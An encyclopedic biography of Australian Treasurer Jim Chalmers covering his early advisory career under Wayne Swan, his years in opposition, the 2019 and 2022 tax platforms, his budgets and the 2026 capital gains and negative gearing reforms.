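# Jim Chalmers: from Wayne Swan's chief of staff to Treasurer of Australia

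## How did Chalmers come to run a Treasurer's office?

Jim Chalmers (born 2 March 1978) is an Australian politician of the centre-left Labor Party. He has been Treasurer of Australia since 23 May 2022, under Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, and has sat in parliament since 2013 for Rankin, an electorate in the south of Brisbane, Queensland. Before entering parliament, he worked mostly as a researcher and adviser for Labor and its politicians. From 2010 to 2013 he ran the private office of an earlier Treasurer, Wayne Swan.

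### Treasurer, chief of staff, faction

The Treasurer is the cabinet minister responsible for economic policy, taxation and the government's annual budget. According to the Parliamentary Education Office's *What are the major differences between the roles of Federal Treasurer*, the job also covers foreign investment, official statistics and superannuation, Australia's retirement savings system. A separate Minister for Finance looks after government property, grants and contracts. The Treasurer's department is the Treasury, whose staff are public servants who must be politically neutral and who stay when governments change.

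A chief of staff is a political appointee who heads the minister's private office. Until the early 1970s public servants filled these offices, but ministers then began hiring more widely. In 1984 Parliament passed a separate employment law for political staff to deal with a "blurring of the lines" between their advice and that of public servants, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Understanding the System*. About 12 to 18 people now report to a cabinet minister's chief of staff, according to the Commission's *The Operating Environment of a Ministerial Office*. These advisers can give the minister a different view from the department's, but they cannot give orders to public servants, and the minister makes the final decision. An insider's account in the news outlet Crikey gives most weight to the chief of staff's role as principal adviser, the person a minister should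 consult last before a big decision. That kind of influence depends on access and trust, and it leaves little evidence for biographers.

Factions matter to anyone who wants a career in Labor. The two main ones are the Left, which includes Albanese, and the Right, which includes Chalmers. They bargain over posts and sometimes over legislation. According to Johns's *Full list of Australian Labor Party factions and politicians aligned to them*, party powerbrokers use quotas to decide who may stand for election and to influence who gets a frontbench job. Andrew Leigh, a Labor assistant minister who belongs to neither faction, attacked this system in a speech covered in The Conversation's *Andrew Leigh calls out how Labor's factional duopoly is undermining the party*. He said that in most states, someone outside the factions has virtually no chance of preselection, the process by which the party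 picks its candidates. Leigh has an interest in the matter, since many people think his independence has held back his own promotion, but few in the party would dispute that belonging to a faction helps.

### Two universities and a thesis on Paul Keating

Chalmers graduated from Griffith University in Brisbane in 1999 with a Bachelor of Arts and a Bachelor of Commerce. According to the Australian Treasury, he also has first-class honours in public policy from Griffith. He received his doctorate, in political science rather than economics, from the Australian National University in Canberra in 2004, though some accounts wrongly attribute it to Griffith.

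The thesis dealt with Paul Keating, who had been a reforming Treasurer before serving as Labor prime minister from 1991 to 1996. Chalmers studied his prime ministership to explain where a prime minister's power comes from. Political scientists had long argued about this, and some held that the office had become close to a presidency. Chalmers (2004), in *Brawler statesman*, took what he called an interactionist approach, which holds that power lies in the institutions around a leader and that his dealings with them determine how much of it he has. Keating dominated his cabinet and his caucus (the body of all Labor members of parliament) partly through his personal style, but above all because his colleagues accepted it. The voters did not, and they removed him from office in 1996. On this account, a prime minister may behave like a president, but only for as long as the party and the public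 accept it.

Crikey (2022) revisited the thesis after Chalmers became Treasurer and identified five reasons he gave for Keating's success: the authority Keating gained from an election win that few had expected, his charm, a factional system that protected him, his ties to leading union figures, and a busy policy agenda that appealed to Labor's heartland. The reviewer thought most of the argument was self-evident, or apparently so, which seems fair for the general claim. The list is more informative, because three of the five items (factions, unions and heartland) concern the Labor Party itself, and Chalmers was working in the party's head office when he submitted the thesis.

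### From party research to Swan's staff

Chalmers had held office in local Labor branches since 1997, when he was 19. The fullest list of his jobs, the Parliament of Australia's *Hon Dr Jim Chalmers MP*, begins with his work as a research officer in the Queensland Department of the Premier and Cabinet from 1999 to 2001. In 2001 he tutored in politics and public policy at the Australian National University and the University of Canberra. From 2002 to 2004 he was Labor's national research manager and, for the second half of that period, also secretary of its National Policy Committee.

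Swan hired Chalmers as his media adviser in 2005, when Swan was shadow treasurer, the Labor opposition's counterpart to the Treasurer. In 2006 Chalmers became deputy chief of staff to Kim Beazley, then leader of the opposition, and later that year a senior adviser to Morris Iemma, the Labor premier of New South Wales. He spent part of 2007 as general manager of a firm called CPR (Qld). Labor won the federal election that November, Swan became Treasurer, and Chalmers returned to him as deputy chief of staff and principal adviser. He became chief of staff in 2010.

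The Australian Public Service Commission notes that work in a minister's office used to be a temporary posting, but people now make whole careers of it and often serve the same politician in opposition and in government. Chalmers clearly fits this pattern. Judging by the dates, he seems to have got into the Treasurer's office through his record in research, media and party policy, and his earlier work for the man who became Treasurer. He had a commerce degree but had never worked as an economist.

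### What Swan's Treasury faced

The government's first economic worry was inflation. Unemployment had fallen to 3.9 per cent in February 2008, the lowest in 33 years, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, the central bank, was still raising interest rates in March. Swan's first budget, that May, was mildly contractionary. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, credit became scarce around the world, and within weeks the main threat was recession instead of inflation.

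*Australia's response to the global financial crisis*, a 2009 speech by Kennedy, a Treasury official, describes the sequence of measures. The Reserve Bank cut its interest rate by a full percentage point on 7 October 2008. On Sunday 12 October the government guaranteed all bank deposits and, for a fee, the banks' wholesale borrowing. Two days later it announced a stimulus of A$10.4 billion, about 1 per cent of GDP, including $8.7 billion in cash for pensioners and low-income families. Another $4.7 billion for infrastructure followed in December. The largest package came on 3 February 2009. Kennedy puts it at $42 billion, while other accounts say $43 billion. By Kennedy's figures, 70 per cent of it was for infrastructure, including $14.7 billion for school buildings.

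Prime Minister Kevin Rudd, his deputy Julia Gillard, Swan and the finance minister Lindsay Tanner took these decisions. The best account is *The Treasury and the Global Financial Crisis (A)* ('t Hart and Wanna, 2011), which draws on Treasury documents and interviews with officials. Treasury had missed the recession of the early 1990s and was determined not to miss another. Its Secretary, Ken Henry, summed up his advice as "go hard, go early, go households". Officials preferred cash to tax cuts because cash would arrive sooner, and they accepted that some of it would go to people who had died or were living abroad.

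Australia had only one quarter of falling output, and unemployment peaked at 5.9 per cent. The strongest case that the stimulus worked comes from inside Swan's office. In *Australia and the Great Recession*, Barrett (2011) subtracted what the spending had probably added from actual GDP. He assumed that households spent 30 per cent of the cash payments at once and 20 per cent in each of the next two quarters, and saved the rest. For public investment, he assumed that each dollar added a dollar of demand. He then took 15 per cent off both for imports. On these assumptions, without the stimulus, output would have fallen by 1.2 per cent in the December quarter of 2008, grown by 0.1 per cent in the March quarter, and fallen by 1.4 per cent in the June quarter.

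That is a much worse year than Australia had, but it is not quite a recession. The usual definition requires two falls in a row, and Barrett's two falls have a flat quarter between them. Earlier Treasury modelling, which he also cites, did show three falls in a row. His second argument depends less on the quarter-by-quarter path. About $40 billion went into the economy over five quarters, and he calculates that the stimulus made the difference between growth and none unless each dollar added less than 18 cents to output. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that each dollar added around 70 cents in Australia.

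The economist Tony Makin, in a 2016 report for the Treasury, gave the credit instead to lower interest rates, a cheaper Australian dollar, Chinese demand for minerals and a flexible labour market. Fenna and 't Hart, in *The 53-billion-dollar question*, present both sides but don't choose between them, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the spending. They also note that most of the school projects got under way only after the threat of recession had passed, and that a rushed home insulation scheme ended in scandal after four apprentices died. Still, Makin wrote that the stimulus was "not primarily responsible" for Australia avoiding recession, which leaves room for it to have helped. The dispute is over how much it helped, and it will probably stay open.

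The budget went from a projected surplus of 1.8 per cent of GDP for 2008–09 to a deficit of 2.7 per cent, and the government forecast a deficit of 5.7 per cent for the following year. The government estimated that two-thirds to three-quarters of the deterioration came from the downturn itself rather than policy choices, as tax receipts fell and welfare payments rose. Labor still promised a quick return to surplus. It failed to deliver one under Gillard, who replaced Rudd as prime minister in 2010, and the opposition campaigned on the deficit in 2010 and 2013. The next surplus came in 2022–23, when Chalmers was Treasurer.

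### How much of this was Chalmers?

The economist Chris Barrett, who later defended the stimulus in print, was Swan's chief of staff from late 2007 to 2010, throughout the financial crisis. The Conversation's *Chris Barrett becomes new head of the Productivity Commission* confirms that Chalmers was his deputy, and reports that Chalmers, by then Treasurer himself, appointed Barrett to lead the commission, the government's independent advisory body on economic reform. Chalmers ran Swan's office only later, when the government was trying to return the budget to surplus.

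The sources show a little more about what Swan's office did than about what Chalmers did. From October 2008 to January 2009 senior Treasury officials briefed ministers almost every day and dealt constantly with the staff of Swan and Rudd. Key advisers sat with the four ministers over the weekend when they put the first package together. One official told 't Hart and Wanna that business lobbying sometimes led the minister's office to press for "more action", which the department then had to resist. Around the end of 2008 officials wanted to spend in stages and watch the effect of each, while Swan leaned towards one big package in the new year. His staff may well have influenced that preference, but the case study names none of them. Its interviewees were all Treasury people, who would naturally remember the Treasury's part best.

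In an author's note, Chalmers's publisher, Melbourne University Press, called him a "key adviser" from the government's first day. That is plausible given his title, but it doesn't link him to any particular decision, so it isn't enough to credit him with the stimulus or to blame him for the missing surplus. He can fairly claim to have seen up close how a Treasurer handles a crisis, and then how a broken budget promise damages a government.

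Swan had made a fierce public attack on Rudd during the struggle between Rudd and Gillard for the Labor leadership. By August 2013 Rudd was prime minister again and Chalmers was a Labor candidate in the coming election, so the question of who had written the attack was delicate. ABC News reported on 22 August that Chalmers, when asked, did not deny writing it. He did not confirm it either, and his answer is weak evidence that he was the author, because advisers draft much of what ministers say and by convention don't disclose which parts. Swan made the attack in his own name and was responsible for it, whoever drafted it.

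### The Chifley Research Centre and *Glory Daze*

Chalmers left the government in early 2013 and became executive director of the Chifley Research Centre, Labor's official think tank. He was its first full-time director, according to The Guardian's *Julia Gillard's former speechwriter appointed to head Labor thinktank* (2014), and the centre was small, with public funding of about $230,000 a year on top of donations. He stayed for only part of the year because he won the seat of Rankin in September.

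In July, while still at the centre, he published *Glory Daze* (Chalmers 2013), a book about the government he had just left. Although Australia had come through the financial crisis without a recession or mass unemployment, he wrote, many Australians believed their economy was doing worse than some of the wrecked economies of southern Europe. He blamed politics, particularly extreme partisanship and incentives that rewarded politicians for serving themselves. He called the result a deficit of national self-esteem, and warned that if it continued, the country would waste its advantages and find later problems harder to deal with. The political scientist Carol Johnson also reads the book as defining Labor as the party of aspiration and intergenerational mobility, with sound economic management as a condition of both.

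The puzzle was real, but Chalmers had an insider's reasons to prefer this answer, having spent five years in the office of one of the Labor government's main figures. Fenna and 't Hart offer a more mundane explanation, that voters hardly noticed Australia had avoided a recession. They also point to Labor's own problems, including its painful reversal on carbon pricing and its leadership fights, which drowned out any attempt to remind people of its economic record. Voters removed the government two months after the book came out.

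## What did he do in nine years of opposition?

Chalmers entered parliament on 7 September 2013 and spent almost nine years in opposition, the last three of them as shadow treasurer.

### Winning Rankin

The seat of Rankin became available at short notice. Craig Emerson, a minister loyal to Julia Gillard, had held it for Labor since 1998. When Kevin Rudd took the leadership back from her in late June 2013, Emerson left the ministry and announced that he would not stand again. Rudd favoured Brett Raguse, who had represented the neighbouring seat of Forde from 2007 to 2010, but Chalmers won the preselection.

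William Bowe gives the fullest account of that contest in The Poll Bludger's *Electorate*, a guide to the seat. Local party members, who held half the vote, reportedly split 74 to 74. Union delegates held the other half and preferred Chalmers by 36 to 14, so on these figures he won with about 61 per cent overall. The Right's two main unions split, with the Australian Workers' Union backing Chalmers and the shop assistants' union backing Raguse, while most of the Left supported Chalmers.

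Rankin covers 131 square kilometres of Brisbane's outer south and the northern part of Logan City, where Chalmers grew up. Labor is strongest in Logan suburbs such as Woodridge and Kingston, while the areas around Calamvale and Springwood are more evenly divided. Much of the electorate is young families with mortgages. By 2013 Rankin was the only Queensland seat Labor had held continuously since 1984, but the party's margin was down to 5.4 points.

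Australians rank the candidates on the ballot paper, and officials transfer eliminated candidates' votes to the voters' next choices until two candidates remain. Chalmers won the final count in 2013 with 54.78 per cent to 45.22 per cent for David Lin of the Liberal National Party, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Virtual Tally Room* (2013). Chalmers was already ahead on first preferences, and four in five Greens voters had ranked him above Lin.

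| Election | First preferences | Two-candidate share | Change in two-candidate share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 42.18% | 54.78% | −0.63 |
| 2016 | 49.34% | 61.30% | +6.52 |
| 2019 | 41.43% | 56.44% | −4.86 |
| 2022 | 43.95% | 59.09% | +2.65 |
| 2025 | 49.42% | 65.55% | +6.46 |

He has never won half of the first-preference votes, but the seat has not been in serious danger since 2016. His one large setback came in 2019, when Queensland swung strongly against Labor.

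### From parliamentary secretary to shadow finance minister

Bill Shorten, who led Labor from 2013 to 2019, gave Chalmers a junior post almost at once, assisting the shadow ministers. The Parliament of Australia lists Chalmers as shadow parliamentary secretary to the leader and for trade and investment from 18 October 2013. He was also deputy chair of two parliamentary committees, one on tax and revenue and the other on trade and investment growth.

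In October 2015 he became shadow minister for financial services and superannuation, and for sport. After the 2016 election Shorten brought him into the shadow cabinet as shadow minister for finance. This was a quick promotion, less than three years after he entered parliament, though he had more experience of budgets than most new members. He also helped found the Courtyard Group, a forum for Labor politicians and progressive thinkers, and in 2017 he co-wrote *Changing Jobs*, a book about technology and work.

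### The tax platform of 2019

Labor led in the polls for most of that parliamentary term and used the lead to propose large tax changes. The Australian Election Study (2019), an academic survey of voters, identifies two of them as the most important and contentious.

One Labor policy concerned franking credits. When an Australian company pays tax on its profits and then pays a dividend, the shareholder receives a credit for that tax. If the credit is larger than the shareholder's tax bill, the government pays the difference in cash. A retiree who owes no income tax and receives a $70 dividend from a company taxed at 30 per cent therefore gets another $30. Labor wanted to stop these cash payments, with exemptions for pensioners and charities. Its opponents, the Coalition of the Liberal and National parties, called the plan a "retirees' tax".

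The other was negative gearing, the practice of deducting a loss on a rental property from other income, such as wages. From January 2020, Labor would have allowed this for new purchases only if the home was newly built. Investors already using it could have continued. Labor would also have halved the capital gains tax discount for assets bought from then on. An investor who made $100,000 on a property held for more than a year would have paid tax on $75,000 of it instead of $50,000.

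The Conversation's *Tax policies* lists Labor's other tax plans, including a 30 per cent minimum tax on payments from many family trusts, tighter limits on superannuation concessions, and a temporary 2 per cent levy on incomes above $180,000. Labor also planned to reverse the Coalition's income tax cuts scheduled for 2022 and 2024.

Chalmers and Chris Bowen, the shadow treasurer, presented Labor's costings on 10 May 2019, eight days before the election. The party's tax measures would raise $154 billion over ten years. *Labor's Fair Go Budget Plan* (2019), which Chalmers put on his own website, promised a surplus in 2019–20, the same year as the government, and a surplus of 1 per cent of GDP by 2022–23, four years ahead of the government. SBS's *Labor's costings promise bigger surpluses, sooner* quotes Chalmers calling the Coalition's reputation for economic management "arguably the biggest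 lie of this entire campaign".

The party described the $154 billion as the cost of handouts to "the top end of town" and gave multinationals a prominent place in its pitch, but the figures don't fit that very well. Labor expected about $600 million a year from multinationals, roughly 4 per cent of the total. The largest saving came from the franking credit change, as The New Daily's *Election 2019* (2019) pointed out, and some retirees of modest means would have lost money under it.

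It is harder to say how much of this was Chalmers's doing. Bowen was the driving force behind the franking credits policy. Chalmers, a senior member of the economic team, helped put the package together as a budget and defended it in public. He therefore shares responsibility for it, but nothing suggests that he designed its most disputed parts.

### How Labor read its defeat

Labor's election loss on 18 May 2019 was a shock. One bookmaker had already paid out on a Labor win. The party asked Emerson, Chalmers's predecessor in Rankin, and Jay Weatherill, a former premier of South Australia, to explain the loss. In *Review of Labor's 2019 Federal Election Campaign*, Emerson and Weatherill (2019) blamed a weak strategy, a failure to adapt when Scott Morrison replaced Malcolm Turnbull as prime minister, and Shorten's unpopularity.

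They concluded that the tax policies did not cause Labor's election defeat. They thought the trouble began with Labor's spending program, which had more than 250 costed policies and over $100 billion in new commitments, and needed the taxes to fund it. The program's size let the Coalition persuade insecure, low-income voters that Labor would wreck the economy and that they would lose their jobs. These voters swung against Labor even though the tax changes mostly did not affect them, while the voters most exposed to the franking credits policy swung towards Labor.

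That last finding proves less than it seems to. Better-off city voters were moving to Labor over climate change, and Emerson and Weatherill wrote that these voters did so despite the tax policies. Without those policies, more of them might have moved. The review also describes the taxes and the spending as one package, so it is difficult to blame one and not the other. Rodan's *Does the economy trump all else?* (2019), an article on the review, concluded that the review had not quite identified Labor's main problem. Albanese said within days of the loss that the franking policy had plainly hurt, because for some people the refund was a small cheque that paid the council rates or the car registration.

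The recommendations probably mattered more to Chalmers than the diagnosis. Emerson and Weatherill wanted fewer and simpler policies, more attention to growth and jobs, and an end to talk of "the big end of town". They noted that Labor had won only a fifth of the seats in Queensland, Chalmers's home state.

### Why he did not run for leader

Shorten stood down after the defeat, and Albanese declared his candidacy the next day. On the Monday, Chalmers said on the ABC's discussion program *Q&A* that he might run too. He said Labor needed to review all its policies, and when pressed on its emissions target, he answered that "everything's up for grabs", The Conversation reported. He was 41, came from Queensland and belonged to Labor's Right faction, while Albanese was the candidate of the Left.

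The Right did not unite behind him. Joel Fitzgibbon, a New South Wales member of the faction who had threatened to run himself, endorsed Albanese after getting a promise of more attention to regional Australia. Tony Burke, also from the New South Wales Right, had already declared for Albanese, according to The New Daily's *Anthony Albanese turns to God in Labor leadership bid* (2019), which also noted that Chalmers carried the "baggage" of the tax policies. One unnamed MP from the New South Wales Right told The Canberra Times that Chalmers had "massively overestimated" his support and that the faction would campaign against him. The MP's only argument for Albanese was that he should get his chance.

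State loyalties seem to have counted for more here than the usual Left-Right division. Albanese is from Sydney, and much of his support on the Right came from New South Wales. Several Victorian MPs, angry at what they saw as a deal made there, urged Chalmers to stand even though they thought he would probably lose. The Queensland senator Anthony Chisholm also urged him to stand, believing Chalmers could speak to voters in the outer suburbs.

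The voting rules, which gave party members and the caucus half the vote each, were also against Chalmers. Bowen, who had also entered the race, withdrew on the Wednesday because he expected to win the caucus narrowly but lose clearly among the members, who had preferred Albanese to Shorten in 2013. Chalmers was less well known than Bowen, and a contest would have dragged on until 1 July.

He pulled out on Thursday 23 May. The Conversation reported that he could not be sure of winning and that the job would have made it harder to do his share at home. The first reason surely understated how unlikely he was to win. Albanese became leader unopposed, and Chalmers then decided against standing for deputy, a post that went to Richard Marles of the Victorian Right. Although Chalmers had annoyed some senior colleagues, Albanese made him shadow treasurer on 2 June, the job he was best prepared for.

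### A smaller target for 2022

Over the next three years, Labor dropped most of the policies Chalmers had helped promote in 2019. The decisive step came on 26 July 2021, when Albanese and Chalmers (2021) promised in *Labor to Deliver Income Tax Cuts and Certainty on Negative Gearing* to keep the Coalition's legislated income tax cuts and "maintain the existing regimes for negative gearing and capital gains tax". The Conversation called this a small-target strategy, in which an opposition offers few policies for the government to attack. Michael Sukkar, the Assistant Treasurer, responded by quoting both men's past support for the abandoned policy and said voters could not trust Labor on negative gearing. The housing industry's lobby group welcomed the announcement.

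By the 2022 campaign, Labor had one tax proposal left. RMIT's fact-checking page *Promise check* shows Chalmers repeating this position from January to May, ending with a debate at the National Press Club where he said Labor had only one tax reform to offer, "and that's multinationals". Labor expected the multinational tax measures to raise $1.89 billion over the budget's four-year forecast period. That is about a thirtieth as much per year as it had planned to raise in 2019.

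When Morrison gave an "ironclad guarantee" that he would not raise taxes in the next term, the ABC's David Speers asked Chalmers to match it. The transcript, Chalmers's *Insiders 24/04/22* (2022), records his reply that Labor was "not proposing any tax reforms" beyond multinationals. That described Labor's platform but did not guarantee what it would do in government. The 2021 statement on negative gearing and capital gains, however, was a plain commitment about Labor in government, and it was the one people recalled when Chalmers changed both in 2026.

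With tax increases ruled out, he had to explain how Labor would improve the budget. He gave his fullest answer in *National Press Club Q&A 05/04/22* (2022). He argued that the quality of spending mattered at least as much as the quantity of debt, and he expected to save in the "low billions" on consultants, contractors and labour hire. He rejected the Coalition's ceiling on tax, 23.9 per cent of GDP, as arbitrary, and gave no fiscal rule when journalists repeatedly asked for one. He also said it would be hard to foresee surpluses for some time. He had promised surpluses in 2019, but the pandemic had since changed everyone's budget.

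They also asked about the financial crisis, which Chalmers described as his defining experience. A reporter asked which mistakes he had learned from. He joked that he couldn't name any, then said, without giving an example, that Labor was not looking for a re-run and that people learn from all their experiences, good and bad.

His main theme was the cost of living. Prices were rising faster than wages, and he offered cheaper childcare, lower power bills and a policy to get real wages growing again. Childcare was Labor's largest budget commitment. He was fairly frank that the help had limits, saying the temporary cut in petrol tax would probably end whoever won. In February he had told the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association, that Labor's economic plan would lift the "speed limit" of the recovery, according to InDaily Queensland's *It's the economy, stupid* (2022).

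Chalmers had courted business for years. By October 2021 he had spoken at about four Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry conferences as shadow treasurer, by his own count in *Address To The Australian Chamber Of Commerce And Industry* (2021). Carol Johnson, writing in The Conversation in April 2022, reported that he and Albanese both thought Shorten's attacks on the big end of town had been a mistake. She saw a tension in Labor's new approach between raising real wages and cooperating closely with employers, many of whom were opposing wage rises at the time. Labor liked to invoke the consensus that Bob Hawke built as Labor prime minister in the 1980s, but that consensus had eventually led to real wage cuts, with better public services and benefits as compensation. Johnson also doubted that a government could meet its future costs after ruling out nearly every new tax, though she conceded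 that Chalmers might be bolder in office than he sounded on the campaign trail.

### Five ministers for every department

Labor won the election on 21 May 2022. Two days later the Governor-General, David Hurley, swore in Albanese, Marles, Penny Wong, Katy Gallagher and Chalmers, who became Treasurer. Countryman (2022) reported that the ceremony came sooner than usual because Albanese and Wong, the new foreign minister, had to attend talks in Japan the next day. Counting was still going on, and Labor had 75 seats, one short of a majority.

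The caucus had not yet met to choose a full ministry, so the five ran the whole government under the arrangement set out in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Albanese Ministry* (2022). Chalmers was responsible for home affairs as well as the Treasury until the full ministry took over on 1 June.

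## What has he done as Treasurer?

Chalmers has delivered five budgets since he took office in May 2022. He ran surpluses in his first two financial years and deficits after that. In 2026 he got Parliament to pass tax changes that Labor had ruled out before the 2022 election.

### Two surpluses, then deficits

Under Chalmers, the federal budget was in surplus in both 2022–23 and 2023–24. Australia's financial year ends in June, so each May budget includes a late estimate for the year about to end. In May 2023 Chalmers expected a surplus of just over $4 billion for 2022–23. The final figure was $22.1 billion, or 0.9 per cent of GDP, the country's first surplus in 15 years and its largest ever in dollar terms. In May 2024 he estimated the second surplus at $9.3 billion.

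In March 2025 he forecast a deficit of $42.1 billion for 2025–26. By May 2026 the estimate had fallen to $28.3 billion, and the final result was $22.3 billion, or 0.8 per cent of GDP, according to Xinhua's *Australian budget deficit 4.2 bln USD lower than forecast* (2026). For 2026–27 he forecast a deficit of $31.5 billion.

Luck explains much of the gap between the forecasts and the results. Chalmers made his estimate for 2022–23 with less than two months of the year left, so hardly any of the extra $18 billion can have come from new decisions. A strong jobs market and high commodity prices had brought in more tax than Treasury expected. For 2025–26 he credited higher investor income, as well as lower spending than Treasury had forecast.

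In December 2026, Stephen Smith of the forecasting firm Deloitte Access Economics said the budget was in better shape than people had expected when Labor took office (Shteyman, 2026, *Treasurer warns of big hit to revenue in budget update*). He said the government's own decisions had made it worse, but a stronger economy had more than made up for them. That seems right, though a Treasurer can also spend a windfall as fast as it arrives, and the $22.1 billion surplus in Chalmers's first year shows that he didn't.

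Some of the savings Chalmers has reported come from stopping cost overruns, which is useful but different from cutting planned spending. In the 2025 mid-year update, for example, the government presented a $6.7 billion saving on a home battery subsidy whose cost had overrun by $4.9 billion.

### "Values-based capitalism"

In early 2023 Chalmers published "Capitalism after the crises", a 6,000-word essay in The Monthly. He argued that the financial crisis, the pandemic and the energy and inflation shock had exposed how vulnerable the economy was, and that Australia should build something better instead of returning to normal. Rudd had written an essay on the financial crisis for the same magazine 14 years earlier, and The Conversation expected people to read this one partly as a sign of Chalmers's leadership ambitions.

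His main proposal was co-investment, in which public money goes into projects alongside private money. His model was the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned investor in clean energy. He also wanted to redesign markets, mostly by giving investors better information, such as a labelling system for the climate impact of investments. And he promised to "renovate" the Reserve Bank and "revitalise" the Productivity Commission. He answered the objection that governments choose investments badly by saying they should define "priorities, challenges and missions" and not pick winners. This only partly answers the objection, because a public fund still has to decide which projects to invest in.

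The critics on the left thought he had avoided the main issue. Mares (2023), in *Building a better capitalism*, liked the essay's aims but found that it never mentioned wealth or redistribution and referred to tax only once, in a promise to report more openly on tax concessions. Another critic, in The Conversation, noted that Chalmers mentioned neither unions nor the fall in real wages under his own government. This critic also doubted that aged care and education needed more investors seeking a return, since private colleges had already used a student loan scheme to load people with debt for poor courses.

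Both critics wanted the government to raise more tax and saw the coming stage three tax cuts as an obstacle. Chalmers could not easily agree with them in public, because Labor had promised to keep those cuts. In effect, he responded through policy, first in 2024 and then on a much larger scale in 2026.

### Rewriting the stage three tax cuts

The stage three cuts were the last part of the Coalition's income tax plan and were due to start in July 2024. Before the October 2022 budget, Chalmers suggested scrapping or changing them and won considerable support, but Albanese rejected the idea. The government changed them in January 2024, and Chalmers was one of the main advocates of the change.

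The original plan would have applied a single 30 per cent rate to income between $45,000 and $200,000. The new version kept a 37 per cent rate on income above $135,000 and used the money to cut the lowest rate from 19 to 16 per cent. This broke the promise of July 2021, but the promise was fairly easy to break because most taxpayers were better off under the new version. In the March 2025 budget Chalmers added another $17 billion of income tax cuts, aimed at the lowest earners.

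### The Economic Reform Roundtable

Labor won the 2025 election in a landslide, and Chalmers remained Treasurer. From 19 to 21 August he led the Economic Reform Roundtable at Parliament House, an invitation-only meeting of business leaders, unions, community groups and experts. The Australian Treasury described its aim as building consensus on the problems of weak productivity, exposure to global shocks and an unsustainable budget.

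Six months later, the news agency AAP interviewed seven participants. Shteyman's *Roundtable guests urge Jim Chalmers to be bold in May Budget* reported that they were cautiously optimistic. The government had overhauled environmental approvals and paused changes to the construction code. Danielle Wood, by then chair of the Productivity Commission, called these "genuine productivity reforms", but said productivity gains come in small steps, and even a big change to company tax might add only half a percentage point. The economy was no more efficient than it had been seven years earlier, though six months is too short a time to judge the roundtable by that.

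There was also less agreement than the praise suggests. Andrew McKellar, the head of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, regretted that nobody had considered workplace rules. Sally McManus, the secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, blamed low productivity on businesses that had stopped investing in skills.

The roundtable probably mattered most as preparation for tax reform. At its end, Chalmers promised to make the tax system fairer to younger people and to encourage business investment. Few expected quick results. Robert Breunig, a tax specialist at the Australian National University, thought major reform was unlikely in the next budget because it usually takes decades and needs support from both sides of politics. Two months later, Chalmers announced major reform without the opposition's support.

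### The tax changes of May 2026

The budget of 12 May 2026 changed the tax rules for capital gains, rental losses and family trusts. The rules below come from *Tax reform for workers, businesses and future generations*, the official statement by Albanese, Chalmers and Gallagher.

From 1 July 2027, indexation replaces the 50 per cent capital gains discount, which dates from 1999. The seller adjusts the original purchase price for inflation and pays tax of at least 30 per cent on any gain above that adjusted price.

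Suppose an investor buys an existing house after July 2027 for $500,000 and sells it some years later for $700,000, after prices in general have risen by 10 per cent. The adjusted purchase price is $550,000, so the taxable gain is $150,000. Under the old discount it would have been $100,000. The result depends on how far the asset's price outruns inflation:

| Sale price | Actual gain | Taxable gain, old discount | Taxable gain, indexation |
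|---|---|---|---|
| $580,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| $600,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $700,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |

The taxable gain is therefore smaller than before if an asset's value rises by less than twice the rate of inflation, and larger if it rises faster. In the $700,000 case, a seller on the top tax rate of 45 per cent would owe $67,500 instead of $45,000. The 30 per cent minimum affects people on lower rates, such as those who wait to sell until a year when they earn little. Pensioners and others on income support are exempt.

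The changes don't apply to gains that build up before July 2027, which keep the discount whenever the owner sells. The family home stays exempt, and investors in new housing can choose between the two systems.

Negative gearing will also apply only to newly built homes from July 2027. Landlords can still use a loss on an established house to reduce tax on other residential property income, including a gain on sale, but not on wages. They can carry any unused loss forward. People who owned a property before 7.30 pm on budget night keep the old rules until they sell it.

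The trust changes apply to discretionary trusts, in which a trustee decides each year who receives the income. Families can use these trusts to direct income to members on low tax rates. In 2022–23 families with such trusts paid an average tax rate about 4 percentage points lower than families on similar incomes without them. From 1 July 2028 trustees will have to pay at least 30 per cent tax. Farm income, charitable trusts and several other categories are exempt.

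Chalmers presented the package as help for workers and first home buyers. It also included a $250 annual tax offset for workers. About 83 per cent of the benefit of the capital gains discount went to the top tenth of taxpayers by income, and over 80 per cent of new lending to investors was for existing homes. The government expected the reform to add about 75,000 homeowners over ten years, a modest number for such a contentious change. It noted that house prices had risen more than 400 per cent since 1999, but conceded that a supply shortage and other factors had contributed.

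### What Labor had told voters

Before the 2022 election, Labor promised not to change negative gearing or the capital gains discount, and it kept both through its first term. Labor did not take a bold agenda to the 2025 election either, as Shteyman noted, so when reports of a capital gains change appeared in early 2026, the opposition called it a "cash grab" without a mandate.

The opposition had a fair point. The new rules resemble the tax plan Labor lost with in 2019, which would also have taxed $150,000 in the $700,000 example, and they go further by adding a minimum rate. Voters never got to accept or reject them at an election. Aruna Sathanapally, who runs the Grattan Institute think tank and spoke on tax at the roundtable, argued that a mandate for economic reform can come from public discussion instead. Discussion can prepare people for a change, but it is a weaker basis for one when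 the governing party had earlier promised the opposite.

### From budget night to law

Labor had no majority in the Senate, and the Coalition and One Nation opposed the bill, so the government turned to the Greens. In March the Greens had backed lower tax concessions for superannuation balances above $3 million in exchange for more substantial tax reform, according to Brownlee (2026) in *Superannuation tax changes finally pass both houses*. In June they obtained a ban on self-managed superannuation funds borrowing to buy residential property, Brownlee (2026) reported in *Labor strikes deal with Greens to enable passage of tax changes*. Chalmers also accepted a longer inquiry into changes to the national disability insurance scheme, and admitted that the delay would cost money. Parliament passed the capital gains and negative gearing changes on 25 June.

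By then he had made several concessions. The largest raised the turnover limit for an existing capital gains concession from $2 million to $10 million, which made all 2.7 million active small businesses eligible, as he set out in the Australian Treasury's *Tax reform bill passes the Parliament* (2026). A second law, in August, dealt with people who acquire an interest in a property through inheritance or a relationship breakdown. When journalists asked why the government had not foreseen such problems before the budget, Chalmers replied in the Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Canberra* (2026) that major tax reforms always need consultation and several bills, and that the Howard government had needed about 30 pieces of legislation for its capital gains changes around 1999.

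Phil Lowe, a former governor of the Reserve Bank, thought it was a mistake to extend the capital gains changes beyond housing, because they could reduce growth and investment. Chalmers answered that it made little sense to remove one distortion and create another. He said that over 20 years the discount had over-compensated investors in established city housing for inflation and under-compensated some other investors.

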